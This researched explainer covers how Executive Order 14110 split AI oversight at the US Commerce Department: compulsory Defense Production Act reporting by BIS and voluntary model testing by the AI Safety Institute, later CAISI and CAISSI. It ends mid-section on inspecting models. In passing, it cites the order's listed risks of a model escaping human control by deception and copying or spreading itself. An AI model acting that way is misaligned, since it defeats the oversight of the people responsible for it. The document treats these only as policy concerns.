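# Compulsory AI Reporting and Voluntary AI Testing at the US Commerce Department

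## Which offices and laws were involved?

One office in the US Department of Commerce could require the developers of the largest AI models to answer its questions, while another could test those models only if the developers agreed.

President Joe Biden set up this arrangement on October 30, 2023, when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, could require reports on AI. The AI Safety Institute, a new unit that the Commerce Department placed inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could only request AI testing. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, but both offices still operate, the institute under its third name.

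### BIS and NIST before AI

The Commerce Department promotes American business and runs the census and the weather service. Its security arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes the rules on which sensitive goods and technologies American firms may sell abroad, issues the licenses and pursues violators. In slides for a 2017 aerospace conference, BIS listed another duty, helping to keep the "defense industrial base" (the companies that supply the armed forces) technologically superior.

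To learn how those companies are doing, BIS sends them compulsory questionnaires called industrial base surveys. In June 2012 it began one on the space industry with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. According to BIS's *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive' Final Dataset Findings*, the government had had "limited visibility" into the lower levels of the supply network and wanted to understand all of it. Such surveys are routine. In a 2025 notice, BIS estimated that 28,000 respondents would each spend 8 to 14 hours on the answers, and it listed their obligation to respond as "Mandatory." The legal basis is section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government compel companies to provide information.

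The survey power is narrower than the export power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop a sale by refusing an export license, but a survey only requires companies to answer its questions. BIS cannot use the survey to forbid what it learns about. On its page for one recent survey, BIS assures companies that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding.

Biden applied the survey power to AI developers. His instruction went to the Secretary of Commerce and did not name the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but BIS already had the staff and regulations for the job. It ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed in September of that year to make the reports regular. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the plan "would build on BIS's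 long history conducting defense industrial base surveys."

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. Its scientists have since worked on atomic clocks, computer chips and electronic health records. Laboratories can check the accuracy of their instruments against NIST's reference materials, but are not required to. NIST had already taken the same voluntary approach to AI before Biden's order, with a guide called the AI Risk Management Framework.

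NIST's *General Information* describes the agency as "non-regulatory," and *NIST*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, confirms that it neither regulates industries nor enforces mandatory standards. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Congress gave NIST the job of advancing measurement and helping industry, but no authority to inspect a company, demand its records or fine it for refusing, so NIST negotiates when it wants something from a firm. Its work with the data company Scale AI, for example, rests on a joint research agreement that the two announced in February 2025. That work produced a test of 600 chemistry questions for AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

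### Why the order needed a statute

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, often telling officials who work for him what to do. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for Congress, an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power from the Constitution or from a law that Congress has passed.

Companies do not work for the president, so a president can give them binding orders only when the Constitution or a statute grants that power. Without it, a presidential proclamation is "at best hortatory," an appeal that the public may ignore, according to an older Congressional Research Service guide, *Executive Orders*. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952 when it ruled against President Harry Truman, who had ordered the government to seize steel mills during the Korean War and had to return them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's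 power to issue an order must stem from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, a passage that the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* still gives as the rule.

Biden could therefore tell NIST's director to write guidelines for testing AI systems without any further authority over companies, since they didn't have to follow the guidelines. When he told the Secretary of Commerce to "require" reports from companies, he cited the Defense Production Act because their duty to respond had to come from that law. For separate rules on foreign customers of American cloud-computing companies, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers in a declared national emergency.

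Without a statute behind it, companies could have ignored the demand for reports. The order mattered too, because it directed officials to work on AI in particular, but it was easier to undo. A later president can generally revoke an earlier one's orders, as Richards noted. Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers, but it could not repeal the statute.

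### The terms in the order

Biden's order defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine an AI model's output for a given input. A modern model consists largely of these weights, so anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, the model itself. Biden therefore wanted companies to report who held the weights and how the companies protected them.

A training run is the process that sets a model's weights. The developer feeds data through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times, often for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Engineers use the phrase for any training of a model. The Federal Register text defines it only in the passage on cloud computing, where it has the narrower meaning of a foreign customer using an American provider's computers to train a large model that could help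 in cyberattacks.

Computational operations measure the size of a training run. One operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A floating-point operation works on numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, which allows for fractions and very large values. An integer operation works on whole numbers. Biden's order counted both, and its main threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This measure is useful because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, from the number of chips and the hours it plans to use them, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

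"Dual-use" is an older term for technology that serves both harmless and harmful ends. Madhu Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, gave FedScoop an example from chemistry, where the same process of synthesis can yield a good material or a bad one. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model of the sort that underlies chatbots. Biden's order joined the two ideas. A "dual-use foundation model" was one that

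- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learned from the data directly (by predicting the next word of a text, for instance) without people labeling each example;
- had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- worked across a wide range of contexts; and
- performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health and safety, or would do so after easy modification.

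Biden gave examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, which could enable powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control by deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse questions about weapons counted if the underlying model could answer them.

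A developer needs red-team testing to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The order defined this as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." Testers act as attackers or reckless users, try to get harmful answers out of the model, and watch for behavior that its developer did not intend. Either a company's own staff or outsiders can do this. BIS could demand the results of tests that companies had run themselves, while the institute hoped to run its own tests, if possible before a model's public release (known as pre-deployment testing).

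### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Biden had assigned the testing guidelines to NIST's director, and the department set up the institute to do such work. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as supporting standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could test for new risks.

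The institute depended on outside cooperation from the start. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," Raimondo told the summit, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. A day later NIST (2023) invited outside organizations to join a consortium on AI testing, and after a year the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members. In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

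No statute created the AI Safety Institute, although the spending law for fiscal year 2024 included $10 million to set it up, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. A spending law supplies money, usually for a year at a time, whereas an authorizing law would establish the office and fix its duties. A year after the founding, the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) objected that Congress had given no formal authorization. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the office into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) gave its purpose as "to establish a center on artificial intelligence," although the center had opened two and a half years earlier.

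The Commerce Department's AI testing office has no statute of its own, which makes it easy to rearrange. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* because the core mission continued. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "SI," for superintelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). By mid-October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials out of the Commerce Department's chain of command and to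 the White House. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that this arrangement was already operating informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A founding statute would not by itself have given the institute power over companies. NIST has had one since 1901 and still cannot compel anyone. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says the 2026 bill would mostly let the center continue its present work on a more stable basis, and that nobody at the leading AI companies is "legally obliged to listen" to its staff. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, still lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the center's tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to CDO Magazine's *Center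 for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Timeline

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 1, 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute at NIST.
- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the institute.
- **September 9, 2024:** BIS proposes a rule that would make AI developers report regularly.
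- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025:** Lutnick renames the institute CAISI.
- **By May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit to a voluntary review of new models.
- **June 25, 2026:** The House Science Committee advances a bill to put CAISI into law.
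- **September 2026:** Trump orders agencies to write "SI" for "AI," and CAISI soon becomes CAISSI.
- **October 12, 2026:** News breaks of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

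## What did Executive Order 14110 tell each office to do?

Biden gave both instructions in section 4 of the order, and both went to the Secretary of Commerce, then Gina Raimondo. Section 4.1 covers NIST's voluntary guidelines and section 4.2 the compulsory reports. The text in the Federal Register differs on nearly every point that matters to a company:

| | Section 4.1(a): guidelines | Section 4.2(a): reports |
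|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Secretary, "acting through" NIST's director | The Secretary |
| Main verb | "Establish" guidelines | "Require" companies to provide information |
| Deadline | 270 days (July 26, 2024) | 90 days (January 28, 2024) |
| Statute cited | None | Defense Production Act |
| Demand on companies | None | Reports "on an ongoing basis" |

### What NIST had to write

NIST had two jobs under section 4.1(a). The first was to write general advice on building and releasing AI systems safely, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards." This included a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) and another to its advice on secure software. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for measuring what AI systems can do, focusing on abilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

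NIST's other job was to write guidelines for red-team testing that would enable, rather than require, developers to test their own systems, especially developers of dual-use foundation models. The guidelines were not to cover AI inside national security systems. NIST was also to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help provide places to run such tests.

These guidelines were voluntary, and Section 4.1 did not require a model to pass NIST's tests before release. The White House's public fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made the guidelines sound firmer. It said NIST would set "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing to ensure safety before public release," so a reader could easily conclude that passing these tests was mandatory.

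Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan and build tools for checking whether a model's output could contribute to nuclear, chemical, biological or other threats. The department had to consult private AI laboratories, but the order did not require any company to submit a model for testing with these tools.

### What companies had to report

The duty in section 4.2(a) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so it could begin before a model existed. Commerce had to require information, reports or records from them on three subjects, and it had to require the owners of large computing clusters to report a fourth:

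- training, meaning any current or planned work on such a model, including the physical security and cybersecurity that protected the training process from "sophisticated threats";
- model weights, meaning who owned and possessed them and how the company guarded them;
- red-team results, together with what the company had done to meet its safety objectives, such as changes that improved the results;
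- large computing clusters, meaning that someone had acquired, built or possessed one, where it was and how much computing power it had.

The first two subjects largely concerned theft of the weights and sabotage, in which an intruder tampers with the training to change how the model behaves. The fourth applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities," not just AI developers, so a cloud-computing firm that never trained a large model of its own might still have to report its machines.

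Biden listed the subjects of the reports and left Commerce to write the questions. Commerce also had to decide how large a model or computing cluster had to be before reporting was required, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, thresholds in the order applied. According to CIO Dive, a senior administration official told reporters that, as the official understood it, the threshold for models would not cover any system then on the market, and called the measure "primarily forward-looking." The same article also applies the threshold to NIST's red-team standards, but the order applies it only to the reports.

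The order defined a dual-use foundation model by what it can do but set the threshold by the amount of arithmetic used in training, so the two did not match neatly. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) suggests that the drafters probably assumed any model above the threshold would meet the definition. That is plausible for big chatbots but less so for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold. Such a model may be useful only in biology, and the definition requires one that works across a wide range of contexts.

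The order said the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports, so companies owed nothing until Commerce asked, although Morrison Foerster also described the order as placing "direct obligations on private actors." BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register, gives that date.

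On the day Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce said in a press release that NIST would "lead technical work on AI safety" and that BIS would invoke the Defense Production Act to make developers report how they tested their models and protected them from theft. The order itself required companies to inform the "Federal Government" without naming an office, as the law firm Covington pointed out that week. Covington also noted that Biden had cited the Defense Production Act without saying which part of it he was using, and thought section 705, the survey power, the most relevant.

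Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. This separate duty rested on emergency economic powers, as Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75*.

### The clause that joined the two halves

Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) linked the reports to the guidelines. Companies were to report how their models had performed in relevant red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1. NIST could not make a company test anything, but through this clause its guidance would help determine which results a company had to report to the government.

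The timing was awkward, because the reports were due to start six months before NIST had to finish its guidance. Biden therefore added an interim rule. Until the guidance existed, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers:

- making it easier for "non-state actors," such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
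- finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which are ways of attacking through them;
- using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events";
- self-replication or propagation, in which a model copies itself or spreads.

This list does not match the dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the interim list includes only biological ones. Under this sentence, a company that had tested whether its model could help someone make nerve gas did not have to report the result. The third item is the vaguest. It plainly covers influence operations such as automated propaganda, but "real or virtual events" is broad enough to include a model that operates websites or machinery through software.

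The permanent rule was harder to interpret than the interim one. On a narrow reading of "based on guidance," companies had to report only tests that followed NIST's method. Covington read it roughly this way, describing reportable results as those from exercises that "follow NIST guidance." Under that reading, a company could test in its own way and have nothing to report, so the government might have learned less after NIST finished its guidance than before. On a looser reading, NIST's guidance would only show companies which kinds of tests the government wanted to hear about.

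BIS avoided the problem in its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register by asking for the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" and dropping the words that tied those results to NIST. Section 4.2(a)(i) of Biden's order lists three items, but BIS's summary of what the section "mandates" adds a fourth, covering "other information" about the safety and reliability of models or about risks to national security. This item would have let BIS ask about almost any safety matter, whether or not the company had tested for it.

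Despite BIS's omission, the administration still planned to make the link. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described the plan in June 2024 on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024), which brings together officials and AI experts. He said the institute would publish its first guidance by the end of July, on matters such as how to test whether a system raises the risk of biological weapons. "We will then build our questions to the companies," he said, on the basis of that guidance. He also expected companies to change their own procedures.

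The guidance came out on schedule, though as a draft. According to PubKGroup's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance*, Commerce published it at the 270-day mark to help developers assess and reduce the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models. METR's *Why legible and faithful reasoning is valuable for safely developing powerful AI* gives the title of the institute's document as "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent the institute suggestions on the draft. Biden had not specified whether a draft was enough to end the interim rule, which applied "prior to the development of guidance." That phrase could mean the first published version or the final one.

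Critics saw the link as a way to give NIST's advice the force of law. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote that developers would have to send the government reports on how well their AI "conforms with NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards." Cruz had a point, since a company that must report results based on NIST's guidance has a reason to follow it. But the order asked for test results and a description of safety measures. It set no minimum score, and section 4.2 contained no penalty for poor results. Cruz also wrote that officials could monitor every company that was even considering an AI model. That overstates the duty, which covered only potential dual-use foundation models.

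### Results, but no duty to test

Section 4.2 required companies to disclose test results but not to run tests. The clearest evidence is the interim rule, which covers testing "that the company has conducted." A company that had conducted none could have said so and still met its obligation under that sentence.

Some readers at the time thought the order also required testing. Covington wrote that it "requires red-teaming and the reporting of information." The wording partly supports this reading, because companies had to report "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance" in relevant tests, and a model has no performance to report unless someone has tested it. Morrison Foerster's lawyers wrote that companies must report on "any red-teaming conducted." Their reading fits the interim rule better. It also fits the rest of section 4.2(a), which required companies to provide only information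 about what they were already doing or planning.

The administration's descriptions went further than Covington's. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) promised to make companies "prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone could use them, and share "rigorous independent test results." The order did not require companies to prove safety, get approval before release or hire independent testers. The White House fact sheet's description, that companies must share "the results of all red-team safety tests," was more accurate, but "all" is too broad for both the interim rule, which covers four dangers, and the permanent one, which refers to NIST's guidance.

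Buchanan made a similar claim on the Washington AI Network podcast, saying the administration had used the Defense Production Act to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests" and that they had to turn over detailed results before releasing their systems. The order sets no such deadline. A company that reported regularly would often disclose its results before a release, but only because the reporting duty was continuous.

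Section 4.2 gave Commerce no explicit power to order red-team tests, but voluntary promises by companies partly filled that gap. In July 2023, three months before the order, the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 15 had joined by October. Buchanan said these companies had agreed to independent red-team testing before release. If a company kept its promise, section 4.2 would require it to share any results that fell within the clause. If a company broke its promise, Commerce could learn from the reports that it had not run the test.

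The order required companies to give the government "information, reports, or records." They had to report who held a model's weights and what measures protected them, but they didn't have to supply a copy of the weights or let officials use the model. Buchanan said the companies had "promised" such access and that government testing would start that summer. In December 2024, he told a Washington think tank that there was "no binding anything" from the AI Safety Institute and that companies worked with it on a "100 percent voluntary basis" (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

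Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that the executive order would be effective only if its requirements were clear and it made safety measures mandatory. "We don't need more 'voluntary' frameworks," she said. A senior official said in the same article that the White House had not considered withdrawing AI systems that were already public.

### Why two offices?

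No official seems to have explained publicly why one office should collect reports while another worked on testing. The order gives a purpose for each section but no reason for the split. Section 4.1 is meant to help ensure the development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and section 4.2 to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense. On signing day, the Department of Commerce advertised its "robust combination of reporting requirements and voluntary measures" but did not discuss alternatives.

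Buchanan came closest to explaining the choice of office. When Tammy Haddad, the podcast's host, asked whether companies would send their test results through the Safety Institute, he replied that they would go through the Commerce Department. "The Defense Production Act authority lives with the Bureau of Industry and Security," he said, and the institute's standards would inform what companies had to turn over. His answer suggests that the administration simply used the office that already had the authority.

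BIS already had the authority to send compulsory surveys when Biden signed the AI order. In its proposed rule, BIS traced this authority to Executive Order 13603 of 2012, in which the president delegated it to the Commerce Department. The department then passed it on to BIS. BIS could therefore send a survey almost at once, which mattered with a 90-day deadline.

The law may not have required this arrangement, however. Section 4.2 names only the Secretary, and the department had given the power to BIS by an internal decision, so Raimondo may have been able to give some of it to NIST. If so, the department split the work more out of convenience and habit than legal necessity, but this is an inference that no official has confirmed.

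The survey also suited BIS's usual work. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the reports by the needs of the defense industry, which already used AI in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software. It said the government needed to know how many companies were building powerful models, whether defense suppliers could rely on them, how well they would resist cyberattacks, and whether adversaries might misuse them. But BIS gave these reasons almost a year after Biden signed the order, to justify collecting the reports, so they don't show why his staff chose BIS over NIST.

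Raimondo's answer to Congress in June 2024 had the same limitation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked her why a law meant for wartime supplies should be used to require AI reports. "It's not tanks and missiles," she said, but AI, semiconductors, data centers and drones were the modern equivalent. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a hostile account of the exchange, adds that she hinted that Commerce had used the act because Congress had given it no newer tools, and that she asked for more tools for BIS. That would explain the choice of statute, whose legality was already in dispute, but would explain the choice of office only indirectly.

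The order's drafters have not explained why section 4 divided the work either. Cruz's letter to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the government, cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 in particular. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz argued that this showed groups with ties to AI companies had shaped the rules, but he did not ask about the division of work.

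The drafters may also have wanted companies to trust the institute. Companies might show an unreleased model more readily to scientists who could not compel them than to an office that also enforced export controls. Buchanan's remarks in December 2024 are compatible with this. He said the institute's message to companies was that the government was "open for business," and that engineers at AI companies welcomed its knowledge of subjects such as biology. But he spoke with 42 days left in office, after Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, and was arguing that the institute's work should appeal to both parties. He had good reason to stress its voluntary side, whatever the drafters intended in 2023.

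## How does the Defense Production Act let the government demand information?

Biden cited the Defense Production Act without saying which of its powers he was using. The Act had seven parts, called titles, when Congress passed it in September 1950, during the Korean War. Four of them let the president requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans. Congress let those four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Only one of the three remaining titles fits a demand for reports.

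### Contracts, subsidies and general provisions

Under Title I, an agency can put a priority rating on a contract for its own purchases, and the supplier must then accept the order and fill it ahead of other work. Agencies did this for vaccine contracts during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Title III funds companies that produce what the country needs for its defense, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026 Trump announced plans to spend up to $150 million of this money on oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

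Title VII, "General Provisions," contains the Act's definitions and its expiry date. It also lets companies make agreements with one another that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and lets the government recruit business executives in an emergency. Section 705, in the same title, gives the government a right to information, but no claim on a company's products and no money to offer.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, identified section 705 as the main provision for Biden's order. They did so partly because section 4.2 of the order calls for "information, reports, or records," the same three things that section 705 covers. They thought officials might one day use Titles I and III on AI as well.

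All these powers serve "national defense," which Congress has defined more and more broadly. The definition now includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, along with "any directly related activity." BIS relied on this definition in 2024 when it argued that the defense industry would need powerful AI models. Critics disputed that this argument brought AI reporting under the Act.

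### What section 705 allows

Section 705 entitles the president to seek information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." A regulation can impose an ongoing reporting duty on a whole class of companies, as BIS proposed for AI developers in September 2024. A subpoena goes to a particular person, and a court can enforce it. "Otherwise" allows less formal demands, such as a questionnaire with a cover letter.

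Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, officials can:

- obtain information and require reports;
- require the keeping of records, which could, for example, stop a company from discarding its test results;
- inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property"; and
- take sworn testimony.

They can make these demands of "any person," which under the Act includes individuals, companies, associations, and state and local governments. In the rule that created its survey regulations, published in the Federal Register (2015), BIS added federal agencies to the list. It also explained that a recipient need not sell anything to the military. A company that supplies raw materials several steps before the finished product can receive a survey, as can a university or a charity.

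The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act, but the president judges this "in his discretion." In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and that sentence is now the legal basis for industrial base surveys.

Section 705 lets the government enter buildings and question people under oath, which is more power than it needs to send questionnaires. The section's breadth probably dates from the Act's early years, when the government was controlling prices. The Office of Price Stabilization evidently used the section, since an amendment of June 1953 protected the information it had obtained that way. Congress ended the price controls but kept the investigative powers.

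Congress also wanted to spare companies from answering the same question twice. It told the president to issue regulations requiring officials, before they make an inquiry, to define its "scope and purpose" and make sure that "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency."

BIS's version of this duty is weaker. Under its survey rules (15 CFR part 702), a questionnaire must not duplicate good data "already available to BIS." BIS explained in 2015 that it could therefore request information identical to what another agency held if it could not obtain it from that agency. Under this reading, if a developer gave test results in confidence to the AI Safety Institute, which is also part of the Commerce Department, and the institute could not pass them on, BIS could still demand them from the developer.

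Under a separate law on government paperwork, the White House's Office of Management and Budget also reviews each survey before BIS sends it.

### Penalties and confidentiality

Anyone who receives a survey "must submit a complete and adequate response" by the deadline, according to the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces for respondents. A response that gives only totals is inadequate if BIS asked for specifics. A company cannot use a promise of secrecy to a customer as a reason to refuse, because the legal duty overrides private agreements. It can ask for more time, but extensions are generally no longer than two weeks, and the original deadline still applies while BIS considers the request.

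BIS may excuse a recipient from responding if it has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject or has been in business for less than a year. The last exemption could have helped a newly founded AI company, but BIS does not have to grant it. BIS can also exempt anyone for whom responding would be impractical or take too much time.

If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena for the same information. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Separately, willful failure to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last changed the maximum fine in 1992, when it raised it from $1,000. A $10,000 fine would matter little to a leading AI developer, but prison for an executive or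 contempt penalties, for which section 705 sets no maximum, would be harder to ignore.

A person who receives a subpoena has the right to a lawyer and to a record of their testimony. A company can usually keep its original documents by sending certified copies.

The law also bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the president considers confidential, or that the company has asked them to keep confidential, unless secrecy would harm the national defense. BIS treats all survey responses as confidential from the start. An official who willfully leaks one faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer. A response can be confidential in this sense without being classified as a national security secret.

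The current text does not specify whether passing a response to another federal agency counts as disclosure. The 1953 amendment on price-control information barred disclosure "to the public or to another Federal agency," with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department, but Congress deleted that passage in 1992. The current text therefore left some doubt about how freely BIS could share companies' responses about AI with the testers at NIST.

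### From the president to BIS

Congress gave these powers to the president, who has delegated most of them to departments. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603, signed on March 16, 2012, gave the Secretary of Commerce, among others, the power to conduct industry studies (section 104) and to decide whether secrecy harms the national defense (section 802). The secretary then delegated both powers to BIS, whose head, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, now makes the decisions about secrecy.

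Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order left Obama's order in place. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described Obama's order as the source of agencies' powers under the Act.

A president can also delegate the powers to other departments. In March 2020, Trump delegated his Title VII powers to the secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security for the Covid-19 response. Biden could presumably have assigned the collection of AI reports to a different office with just another executive order.

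### An ordinary survey

A BIS study usually begins with a request from another government agency. BIS and that agency choose recipients likely to have relevant information, and BIS sends each of them a letter explaining the purpose. The electronic questionnaire typically asks about facilities, products, suppliers, customers, employment, finances, research spending and equipment. A company official must certify that the answers are complete and correct. BIS combines the responses into a study with recommendations for making the industry more competitive or better able to meet defense needs.

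The 2012 space survey followed this pattern, and so does a recent one. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, according to a notice on Newsroom America. They wanted to know how costs, delays and the process of qualifying parts for military use were holding the technology back.

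BIS had also looked at AI before. The Commerce Department published a *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* in August 1994, and as of July 2024 Bullock and colleagues knew of no later study of that sector. Their more recent example of BIS's work is a report on the supply chains of the information and communications technology industry, finished in February 2022. Studies like these describe an industry at one time, whereas Biden wanted a continuing account of what individual companies were building and how dangerous it was.

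### The survey of January 26, 2024

BIS sent its first compulsory survey under Biden's order on January 26, 2024, but did not say so in an official notice until September, when it proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024). It did not name the developers it had surveyed, say how many there were or explain how it had found them.

Owners of large computing clusters who trained no models of their own do not seem to have received the survey, although Biden's order covered them too. BIS may have asked developers about their own clusters, since it said it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)," the part of the order that covers clusters.

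On the day BIS sent the survey, Raimondo described it publicly at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. She said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share "the safety data" for officials to review. Bullock and colleagues quote the remark as evidence that the department was using section 705.

Her summary included every new language model, but the order covered only potential dual-use foundation models. She mentioned only safety tests, though the order also covered the protection and ownership of model weights. She also described a continuing duty to report, which a single questionnaire could not impose. A company that answered in February and began training a new model in May would have had nothing further to report unless BIS asked again.

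The administration emphasized the tests. On January 29 the Commerce Department wrote on social media that companies had to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results." Buchanan told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Boak added that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, since NIST was still developing one. Officials would therefore have received results from different tests, making it hard to tell whether one company's model was more dangerous than another's or had only been tested more thoroughly.

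Little else about the survey became public. As of July 2024, Bullock and colleagues had found no published details of the requirements beyond the text of the order and officials' brief statements. In its September notice, BIS mentioned "companies that completed the survey," so at least some answered, but it did not say whether any refused, asked for an exemption or gave incomplete answers.

Confidentiality explains only part of this silence. The law protects what companies submit, so BIS could not publish a developer's test results or the location of its weights. But the protection covers information "obtained" from respondents, and a blank questionnaire contains no such information. BIS could have published its questions and the number of recipients without revealing what any company submitted. The public would at least have known whether officials had asked about all the subjects in the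 order.

### Could officials inspect the model itself?

Section 705 lets the government inspect "property," and a trained AI model is a company's property. Read literally, the section would have let BIS examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's report about it. The government could then have required much of what the AI Safety Institute could get only by agreement.

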